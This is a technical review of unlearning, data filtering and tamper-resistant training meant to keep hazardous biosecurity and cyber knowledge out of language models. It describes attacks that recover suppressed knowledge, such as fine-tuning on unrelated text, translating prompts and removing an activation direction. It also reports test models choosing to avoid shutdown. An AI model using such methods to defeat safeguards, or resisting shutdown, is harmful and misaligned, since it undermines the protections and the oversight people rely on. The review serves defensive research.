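| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Scores on the hazardous-knowledge questions fell most of the way to chance, while the overall MMLU score dropped by only one or two points. Earlier unlearning methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. One of them, SCRUB, lowered the model's MMLU score by seven points and still left it with 43.8% on the biosecurity questions.

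The scores on individual subjects are less reassuring. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, yet after unlearning two of the three models did about as well on them as random guessing. Computer security scores fell by 20 to 38 points. Together these two subjects have 266 questions, less than 2% of MMLU, so Zephyr-7B's large losses on them lowered its overall score by only about half a point. Scores in college biology, a less closely related subject, fell by at most five points. That is seven questions, few enough that the drop could be due to chance.

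Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions only for measurement and did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were less certain that the reduction in risk would be worth the loss of general capability. They suggested that a company could offer the original model to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, and the unlearned model to everyone else.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compared twelve methods on Llama-3.1-8B, another open-weight model. Losses are relative to the original score, so a fall from 60% to 30% is a 50% loss. RMU cut the WMDP score by 48.4% and the score in three neighbouring subjects (virology, college biology and computer security) by 27.9%. Of the other eleven methods, three had almost no effect and four reduced both scores to about chance. The remaining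 four, like RMU, each cut the neighbouring-subject score by more than half as much as the WMDP score.

Ataee and Triantafillou also estimated how strongly each weight affected the model's predictions on a given body of text, and how much unlearning changed that pattern. For RMU, the change was 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on neighbouring text and only 0.24% on Wikipedia text. This fits the finding that a general benchmark barely detects the loss. However, across the twelve methods, the gap between the changes on hazardous and neighbouring text was almost uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in test scores, so the internal measure can't replace a test in the neighbouring subjects.

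Unlearning is easier when the target is separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of biographies of invented authors, which standard methods can remove effectively. Dual-use knowledge is harder to remove because its harmful and harmless uses share concepts.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether unlearning can remove harmful uses of a concept while keeping harmless ones. They fine-tuned models on 2,583 pairs of examples, each containing a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept, and then tried to make the models unlearn the harmful half. One method trained the model to predict the harmful text worse while still training it on the harmless text. On Qwen-2.5-3B, this reduced the overlap with the original harmful answers from 0.68 to 0.12, on a scale where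 1 is a perfect match. But the overlap with the harmless answers also fell, from 0.70 to 0.09, so the method failed to separate the two uses. The test is somewhat artificial because the models had only just learned the examples. A comparison model trained only on the harmless half separated the two uses better than the unlearned models did, which is an argument for never teaching a model the harmful material.

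### Knowledge holes

Subject tests detect damage only in the areas someone chose to test. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for damage automatically in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They defined a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the answer is not in the text that model was meant to forget.

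For RMU, they ran the search on the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. In the first stage, they took keywords from 200 passages of the biology text and had a language model write harmless questions around them. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A judge model gave the highest reward for a valid question that produced gibberish, and further rewards encouraged variety. A filter removed invalid questions and any that overlapped with the forgotten text. This left 105 questions from the first stage and, after near-duplicates were also removed, 75 from the second.

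On the 105 keyword questions, average answer quality fell from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10, and 45.7% of the answers got the lowest score, 1. On the 75 questions from the trained search, the average fell from 7.7 to 1.04, and 98.7% of the answers got a 1. The model's MMLU score fell by only about one point. The model could no longer coherently answer, for example, a question about how virology relates to other sciences, such as molecular biology and medicine.

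The 98.7% figure covers only harmless questions that the search kept because they had already produced the worst answers. It shows that a search can find such questions, but not how often a user would run into one. The 45.7% figure is a better guide to the loss near the hazardous subject, because Ko and colleagues wrote those questions without reference to the model's failures, though it rests on only 48 bad answers.

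Ko and colleagues also found holes when they tested three methods other than RMU on Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 50 harmful examples about subjects such as weapons and drug abuse. Between 31.7% and 75.2% of the keyword questions and more than 80% of the questions from the trained search got the lowest score.

Ko and colleagues then tried to repair one of these models by fine-tuning it on the questions they had found. Its answers to the keyword questions returned to about their original quality, but harmful answers came back too. After one form of repair, 10% of the model's answers to the harmful prompts were harmful again, and 65.5% of the questions found in a new search still got the lowest score. Another form reduced the share of questions with the lowest score to 15%, but 90% of the answers to the harmful prompts were harmful again. Repeating the whole process, with the discovered questions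 added to the retain text each time, also failed. After three rounds the model gave no harmful answers, but 91.7% of the questions from a new search got the lowest score.

### Hidden knowledge can return

The main objection to current unlearning methods is that they mostly hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. If so, a determined attacker can still recover it, while legitimate users lose access to useful knowledge such as basic virology. That loss might be acceptable if the dangerous knowledge were gone.

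The evidence that unlearning removes knowledge was mixed from the start. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from an RMU model's activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. An automated attack that broke the original Yi-34B's refusals in fewer than 50 steps produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on the cybersecurity text used for unlearning, its performance recovered. They therefore recommended RMU mainly for models that stay on a company's own servers, where the company can make unlearning the last training step.

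Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found easier ways around unlearning. They tested RMU and an older method, LLMU, on two models. After LLMU, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 3% on the WMDP biology questions, far below chance, because it gave no usable answer to most of them. Translating the questions into Hindi raised the score to 37.4%. Although its protection was weak, LLMU had lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2%.

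Doshi and Stickland then fine-tuned the unlearned models on ordinary web pages, not selected for hazardous text. After about 20 minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor, all four combinations of model and method returned to within two points of their original WMDP biology scores. Doshi and Stickland concluded that the methods had added a kind of filter that blocks harmful questions but had not removed the information.

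Fine-tuning an unlearned model on unrelated material can restore much of its score on hazardous biology questions. A 2026 experiment tested six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on the WMDP biology questions, and the RMU version scored 28.1%. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RMU version scored 69.5%, although its MMLU score fell by three points. The effect varied a lot between unlearning methods. One version gained only about five points, and another recovered on MMLU as well as WMDP, which suggests that unlearning had damaged its general abilities.

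These benchmark scores overstate how much usable knowledge returns, because a model can pick the right option without being able to explain it. In the same experiment, another technique restored much of the WMDP score by removing a single direction from the model's activations. When the model then wrote out its reasoning, the reasoning supported only 40% to 47% of the answers that had changed from wrong to right. This figure needs care because the samples were small and the rate was only 60% to 63% even for answers that had been right all along. About a third of those answers contained contradictory reasoning, compared with about 7% for the original model. Unlearning therefore probably caused some of the incoherence. This damage would also affect legitimate users, and a multiple-choice score can hide it.

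Some of the apparent recovery may also come from guessing. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at 21 cybersecurity questions whose scores rose after an attack. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of them, twice what chance would predict. This slightly weakens the case against unlearning, but knowledge that is 40% recoverable is still far from erased.

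Experiments on simpler networks support the view that unlearning mostly suppresses knowledge rather than removing it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one logical clause from a network and then fine-tuned it on unrelated clauses. The erased clause came back, and the weights moved mainly in the direction that reversed the erasure. Recovery may not even require training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when the model is compressed to 4 bits per weight, a common way to run it on cheaper hardware.

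Developers may be able to predict some of these failures before release. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes a measure of how accessible the forgotten knowledge remains inside a model. Models in which it was more accessible recovered more of it after retraining, though the correlation was only 0.35. They also needed fewer training steps to recover it, with a stronger correlation of −0.70.

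How much protection unlearning gives in return for the lost capability therefore depends on who has the weights. If users can reach a model only through a company's servers and can't fine-tune it, unlearning adds an obstacle that rephrasing and translation only partly remove. If the weights are public, an attacker can undo the unlearning in minutes unless the developer has also made the model resist deliberate retraining. A student who uses the published model without modifying it still gets poor answers about virology. A hospital that fine-tunes it on discharge letters might restore the hazardous knowledge by accident.

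### More selective unlearning

Sondej and Yang think unlearning damages other knowledge and is easily reversed for the same reason. When they made a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, its knowledge that the capital of Spain is Madrid weakened 84% as much. A model can become less likely to say "Paris" either by losing the fact itself or by losing its general representation of the word "capital". If unlearning mostly disrupts such general representations, it also weakens other facts that rely on them, and later training on almost any related text can repair them and restore the forgotten fact.

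They tested this idea with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack did not restore anything a model had forgotten before its error on harmless text rose by 0.1%, but it usually restored what the model forgot after that point. If this holds more widely, protecting legitimate users and stopping attackers both require avoiding damage to shared knowledge.

An earlier method from the same research group, Disruption Masking, tries to do this one weight at a time. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, compute two gradients for each weight. A gradient indicates which way to change a weight in order to reduce a loss. The unlearning gradient, *g<sub>u</sub>*, makes the model worse on the text to forget, and the retaining gradient, *g<sub>r</sub>*, makes it better on harmless text. The update uses

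$$g = g_u\cdot\mathbf{1}[\,g_u\,g_r>0\,]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the two gradients have the same sign and 0 if they don't, so a weight changes only when both point the same way. RMU lets its two terms pull against each other, whereas Disruption Masking discards the conflicting changes before they can do damage.

The full method, MUDMAN, also trains a copy of the model to relearn the hazardous material and computes the unlearning gradients from that copy. This helps it find knowledge that would otherwise go dormant and escape removal. After an attacker retrained the model, MUDMAN outperformed an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method, by 40%. Most of the gain came from the masking.

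The results call for caution because the largest model had only a billion parameters and the researchers left all biology and health questions out of MMLU. Their limit of a one-point fall in MMLU therefore gave no assurance about the subjects most at risk. In comments on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a reader found the fall in WMDP accuracy surprisingly weak. The researchers agreed that it was underwhelming and mainly blamed poor selectivity and training text that overlapped little with WMDP.

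Their next method, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), filters the activations and gradients instead of individual weights. In the parts of a model that CIR changes, the update to the weights is a product of the incoming activations and the gradients flowing back. CIR looks for patterns that many of the training texts share, on the assumption that a common pattern isn't specific to any one hazardous fact. It finds them with principal component analysis, a standard technique for identifying the directions in which data vary most. It then removes these directions from each activation *a*:

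$$a_{\text{pure}}=a'-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

Here *a′* is the activation after CIR removes the direction of the average activation, and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>k</sub>* are the most common directions. Sondej and Yang removed 24 of these directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, then computed the update from what was left. In the example about France, this should remove more of what the sentence shares with other sentences about capitals and leave more of what is specific to Paris.

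Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B and stopped when the model's error on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. The older methods achieved almost nothing within that limit, so they were allowed a rise of 3%. Sondej and Yang then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on other facts from the same field. CIR's lasting reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as that of the best older method for biology and 30 times as large for cybersecurity. These multiples are so large partly because the older methods had so little lasting effect. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, so an 80-fold advantage means that the best older method lowered it by at most 1.25 points.

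In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested a successor to CIR more broadly, using three models and five datasets, and compared all the methods at the same level of disruption to Wikipedia text. After a fine-tuning attack, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best alternative's. The paper also offers evidence for the shared cause. The most prominent directions in the hazardous biology text corresponded to words like "virus" and "outbreaks", and even "the". The older methods and a simulated attacker put 33% to 41% of the analysed changes into the top 50 directions, compared with about 6% for RepSelect.

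This is good evidence that some of the collateral loss comes from crude methods and isn't inherent in unlearning. It doesn't yet show that a virologist would notice no loss. RepSelect kept MMLU accuracy within 1% to 2% of the original, but RMU's overall losses were similarly small even though its virology scores fell sharply. RepSelect uses harmless biology text as its retain set, which should help, but only separate scores in virology and computer security would show whether it preserves legitimate knowledge in those fields.

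Scale is the other open problem. The CIR experiments targeted 144 biological and 203 cybersecurity questions, and Sondej and Yang estimate that full protection in these fields would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts. Small losses in legitimate capability could add up over that many facts. The method also needs training text that contains little except the hazardous facts, but existing collections are mostly harmless text. Experts would have to write better ones, and publishing them would itself be a security risk.

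## Filtering training data so that hazardous knowledge is never learned

A developer who filters hazardous documents out of the training data doesn't have to remove that knowledge from the model later. Anyone who wants the model to have the knowledge must teach it, which should take far more work than recovering facts still in the weights. But the developer has to sort hundreds of millions of documents before training, and a bad filtering decision is hard to reverse afterward.

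AI companies already filter their training data but publish little about it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered an open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from smaller models that researchers trained to study filtering.

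### How a filter works

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and exam-style questions.

To define the hazardous material, the researchers started with the 24,453 biology papers collected for the WMDP benchmark as text that models should forget. They ran most of these papers through a language model to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled papers were in hazardous ones, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

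Searching for words takes almost no compute, so the filter could check every document against the blocklist. About 92% of the web documents passed this check and went straight into the training data. A classifier fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents then estimated the probability that each document with two or more blocked terms was hazardous. The filter dropped any document that scored above a threshold.

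The filtered models still trained on 550 billion tokens, because the researchers reused some of the remaining text or substituted documents the classifier had approved. A lower score therefore can't be due to less training. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

### How the threshold discards legitimate science

Two measures describe a filter's mistakes:

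$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all hazardous documents}}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{hazardous documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}$$

Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. O'Brien and colleagues chose to filter too much rather than too little. On a set of labelled documents, their blocklist alone had 98% recall and 58% precision. These figures imply that it flagged more than half of the harmless documents in the set, most of which came from general biology papers.

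On the web data, the blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the documents, or about 35 million. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut this to 0.94%, because the classifier rated almost nine in ten of the blocklisted documents as more likely harmless than hazardous. For their main two-stage filter, however, O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, which excluded documents with as little as an estimated 1.05% chance of being hazardous. This filter removed 4.96% of the documents in the final training stage, compared with 9.36% for the blocklist alone.

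A random sample of what the two-stage filter removed includes a review of whether infections help cause Crohn's disease, a study of small RNA molecules in the blood of hepatitis B patients, an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, and a question about protecting C# software from reverse engineering. Losing the basketball article does little harm, but losing the hepatitis study might make the model less useful to a liver researcher.

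O'Brien and colleagues consider the high false positive rate a solvable engineering problem. They are probably right about wrongly flagged documents on basketball and C#. But research on viral vectors is classed as hazardous under WMDP, so even a perfect classifier would discard papers that gene therapists need.

### How much capability filtering removed

The table gives scores, in percent, for the unfiltered model and two filtered ones. Both filtered models used the blocklist alone for the web text. In the final stage, one continued with the blocklist alone and the other added the classifier.

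| Test | Unfiltered | Blocklist only | Classifier added in final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, options hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

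Guessing gives 25% on the WMDP questions. The multiple-choice row leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the row with the options hidden, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, so it couldn't compare them. Both filters brought that score close to chance.

The model with the added classifier averaged 57.9% on the four general tests, up from 56.1%, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA. The blocklist-only model lost 1.7 points on MMLU. That drop is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone, but only one model was trained with each filter, and two training runs can differ by chance.

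These tests provide little evidence about the subjects closest to the hazard. O'Brien and colleagues checked harmless biology with MMLU's high school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with WMDP. RMU did some of its worst damage in virology. The claim that filtering caused no observed degradation in unrelated capabilities may well be true, but it doesn't cover the knowledge a virology student would need.

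The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the hazardous papers more than ten times as long as models given existing safeguards after pretraining. The researchers ran this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the hazardous knowledge, so a hospital that adapts a filtered model to its discharge letters is unlikely to reintroduce it by accident.

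An attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues concede this, but suggest that collecting good hazardous text would be harder. Developers may also be able to increase the amount of fine-tuning an attack requires. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also interrupted pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting it. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning as a model trained with filtering alone.

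Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of scoring documents, including matching the names of hazardous substances and asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each text. Claude was the most accurate on test documents but too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. They then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, filtering the data for only one model in each pair.

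At the chosen threshold, the WMDP score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they measure it against the 25% that guessing would give:

$$1-\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

The filtered model showed no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. But the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so it probably had little advanced chemistry or biology to lose. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology.

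Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to how well it will filter. Adding a second check by Claude to the small classifier slightly increased hazardous knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that the test documents, which a model had written, differed too much from real web pages.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter discards harmless text along with the hazardous passage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) measured this loss while trying to remove medical knowledge but keep biology. They chose medicine as a stand-in because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous skills. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained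 at least one medical token, so a document filter also let a lot of medical text through.

Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label single tokens in context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or to software. They used the labels in two ways. Masking lets the model read the medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. Removal also replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

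In one experiment, token-level and document-level filters removed varying amounts of the training data, from 3% to 50% of all tokens. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered ones predicted biology text better than the document-filtered ones. This is direct evidence that some of the loss in neighbouring subjects comes from discarding text in pieces that are too large.

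To measure how much medicine a model had failed to learn, Rathi and Radford calculated a compute slowdown:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{match}}}$$

The slowdown from filtering is *C*<sub>filtered</sub> / *C*<sub>match</sub>, where *C*<sub>filtered</sub> is the computation used to train the filtered model and *C*<sub>match</sub> is the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal. The model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation.

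The slowdown overstates how well masking works, because masking acts directly on the prediction of medical words. Exam questions are therefore a useful check. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and did not affect scores in other subjects.

An ordinary user can mistake a filtered model's ignorance for knowledge. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A developer would want the model to decline such questions, and Rathi and Radford tested whether they could train it to do so. After training on example refusals, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical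 ones, so its users would also have lost answers to many questions unrelated to medicine.

Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it can't make finer distinctions among unfamiliar subjects. In their tests, it was worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both could not easily train the model to treat them differently.

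### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Filters depend on labels, and some labels will be wrong. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed Selective Gradient Masking, a method that tolerates some of these errors. It keeps the hazardous text in the training data but steers what the model learns from that text into a small set of parameters, which the developer later deletes.

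In a test on Wikipedia, they treated biology as the hazardous subject. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token further. In every layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. They write the model's parameters as two groups, θ<sub>forget</sub> for the reserved ones and θ<sub>retain</sub> for the rest, and train differently on three kinds of text:

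- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but training changes only θ<sub>forget</sub>.
- On a tenth of the other articles, θ<sub>forget</sub> is switched off, so the model learns to work without it.
- On everything else, training proceeds as usual and can change both groups.

After training, the developer sets θ<sub>forget</sub> to zero.

The method can work despite missed labels because unlabelled biology text still tends to change the parameters that already handle biology. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. An ordinary filter that missed the same text would have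 let the model learn from all of it.

The Wikipedia test used a model with 254 million parameters to compare Selective Gradient Masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective Gradient Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. It preserved knowledge of the other three subjects better than the strict filter, but not as well as the weak one.

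The finished model was slightly worse at predicting text on culture, history and geography, where it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 5% less computation. Both filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on these subjects because they had spent more of their training on them. Someone who never asks about biology would therefore do slightly better with an ordinary filter.

Selective Gradient Masking resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. An attacker needed 350 fine-tuning steps to restore the model's biology knowledge after Selective Gradient Masking or strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering and 50 after RMU.

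An earlier form of the idea worked with very crude labels. *Gradient Routing (2024)* used 20 tokens, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to confine virology knowledge to one part of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. After that part was deleted and the model was given some retraining on virology, its prediction error had risen by 0.182 on WMDP's hazardous biology text and by 0.032 on general educational text.

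### Adding text instead of removing it

Developers can also add training text to change how a model behaves rather than what it knows. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to behave badly partly from text about AI systems that do. So they wrote millions of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want, and made these about 1% of the training data for a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

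Each test scenario gave the model two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, and adding the synthetic documents reduced it to 9%. Much of the difference remained after the usual training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Tice and colleagues describe the loss of capability as minimal, with average scores on seven benchmarks falling by two to four percentage points, but scores on some benchmarks fell further. When they added the documents throughout pretraining, scores fell from 85% to 74% on ARC Easy, a school science test, and from 66% to 55% on PIQA. Adding them only in the last 1% of training avoided most of those drops, but the MMLU score fell from 53% to 47%. Chance differences between single training runs may explain some of these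 changes, and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat the runs. Still, given these figures, it is too early to say that the method barely reduces capability.

Adding text to the training data leaves the knowledge a virologist needs in the model, where an attacker can also use it, so it can't replace filtering as protection against misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, and badly for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without any special knowledge.

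### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. When they added a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, the models failed even with the abstract. But no combination of safeguards worked when the models were fine-tuned and then given the same test. A model that can search the web may find such text on its own, although an attacker could run the same search.

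This weakness reduces the loss for specialists, because a virologist can paste a paper into the prompt and ask a filtered model about it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect its filtered model to a database of dual-use research for trusted users only. But a model given one abstract lacks the background that comes from training on thousands of papers, and the experiment tested only questions whose answers were in the abstract.

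It is also unclear how the results carry over to much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, and in the Spanish test, less of the unlabelled text leaked into the remaining parameters of larger models. Both trends are encouraging, but the models had at most 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. How much legitimate users would lose is just as uncertain, because small models know too little advanced science for a test to show how much of it a filter would remove from a large one.

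Specialists in biology already use models trained on filtered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models (2026)* gives two examples. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Vaccine researchers who study such viruses therefore get a model that wasn't trained on the data they need.

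Developers can restore the missing knowledge for approved users. Rathi and Radford found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so they expect a developer could add the dual-use text later without starting again. Selective Gradient Masking produces two models from one training run, one with the hazardous knowledge and one with it deleted. *Mark, Don't Erase (2026)* proposes keeping the knowledge in a single model and training it to answer hazardous questions only after a special marker, which the company's servers can insert but users cannot. Specialists would keep access to the knowledge, but the safeguard depends on the company keeping the weights private, since anyone running the model themselves could insert the marker.

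## Tamper-resistant training for models with public weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer screen requests, switch a user to a weaker model or suspend an account. It can't withdraw the model either, because people keep their copies. Any safeguard has to be in the weights, and the people it should stop can change those weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that attackers have consistently been able to undo the best post-training safeguards within dozens of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the protections for open-weight models immature and put these models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

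Unlike data filtering, which a developer has to decide on before pretraining, tamper-resistant training starts from a finished model.

### How TAR works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which several other teams have since tested. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added an ordinary safeguard. To hide hazardous knowledge, they used a relative of RMU that pushes the activations for each hazardous token towards a random direction. Fine-tuning can easily reverse this, so the main training then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

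1. Fine-tune a temporary version of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points during this attack, test the temporary version on other hazardous text and calculate which weight changes would make the attack less successful.
3. Calculate which weight changes would preserve the original model's performance on harmless text.
4. Apply both sets of changes to the original model and discard the temporary version. This is the outer loop.

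Step 4 is an approximation because it applies changes calculated for the attacked weights to the weights before the attack. An exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each change through all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far too much computation.

Written as a single objective, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,E_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

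where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the two λ values set the balance between resistance and general ability. The tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the model's entropy, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}=\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v$$

Here *p<sub>v</sub>* is the probability that the attacked model gives to token *v*, and the training averages the sum over the hazardous text. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so its entropy can't exceed log 128,256, or about 11.76, which it reaches when it gives every token the same probability. A successful defence therefore leaves the attacker with a model that can't predict the next token in a hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues had also tried maximising the attacked model's prediction error directly, but the model learned to raise the error only for the first few steps of the attack,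 after which the error quickly fell.

The retain term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=E_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta,x)+\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\right\|^2\Big]$$

The first part is the ordinary prediction loss on a harmless text *x*. The second, like RMU's retain term, keeps the activations *h* close to those of θ<sub>0</sub>, the model before the 750 cycles began.

The training ran on eight 80-gigabyte A100 GPUs. At 64 steps per cycle, the developer simulates about 48,000 steps of attack to resist real attacks of 500 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation needed for larger models as a limitation.

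### What the model loses before anyone modifies it

Scores are percentages. The general score is MMLU without the subjects related to the hazard, and the hazard score is the matching part of WMDP. The last column averages results across 26 fine-tuning attacks for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two hazards.

| Hazard | Model | General score | Hazard score | Hazard score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
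| Biosecurity | Unprotected | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | Unprotected | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Unprotected | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU did. The abstract says it did so "while preserving benign capabilities", which seems inconsistent with the drops in general scores of 12.6, 11.7 and 7.5 points, or 10.6 on average. Guessing gives 25%, so the biosecurity version lost about 30% of the original model's advantage over guessing. RMU lost 1.5 points on the same test. The body of the paper is clearer than the abstract about this loss and describes a trade-off between benign capabilities and robustness.

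The general score excludes the subjects closest to the hazard, so the 12.6-point loss comes from subjects such as history, law and economics, where the model was not meant to forget anything. The table has no separate score for legitimate virology.

Some of the damage came from the initial safeguard, which on its own lowered the general score in the biosecurity test from 67.3% to 59.7%. RMU suppressed almost as much hazardous knowledge while lowering the general score much less, so starting TAR with a less damaging safeguard might reduce the loss.

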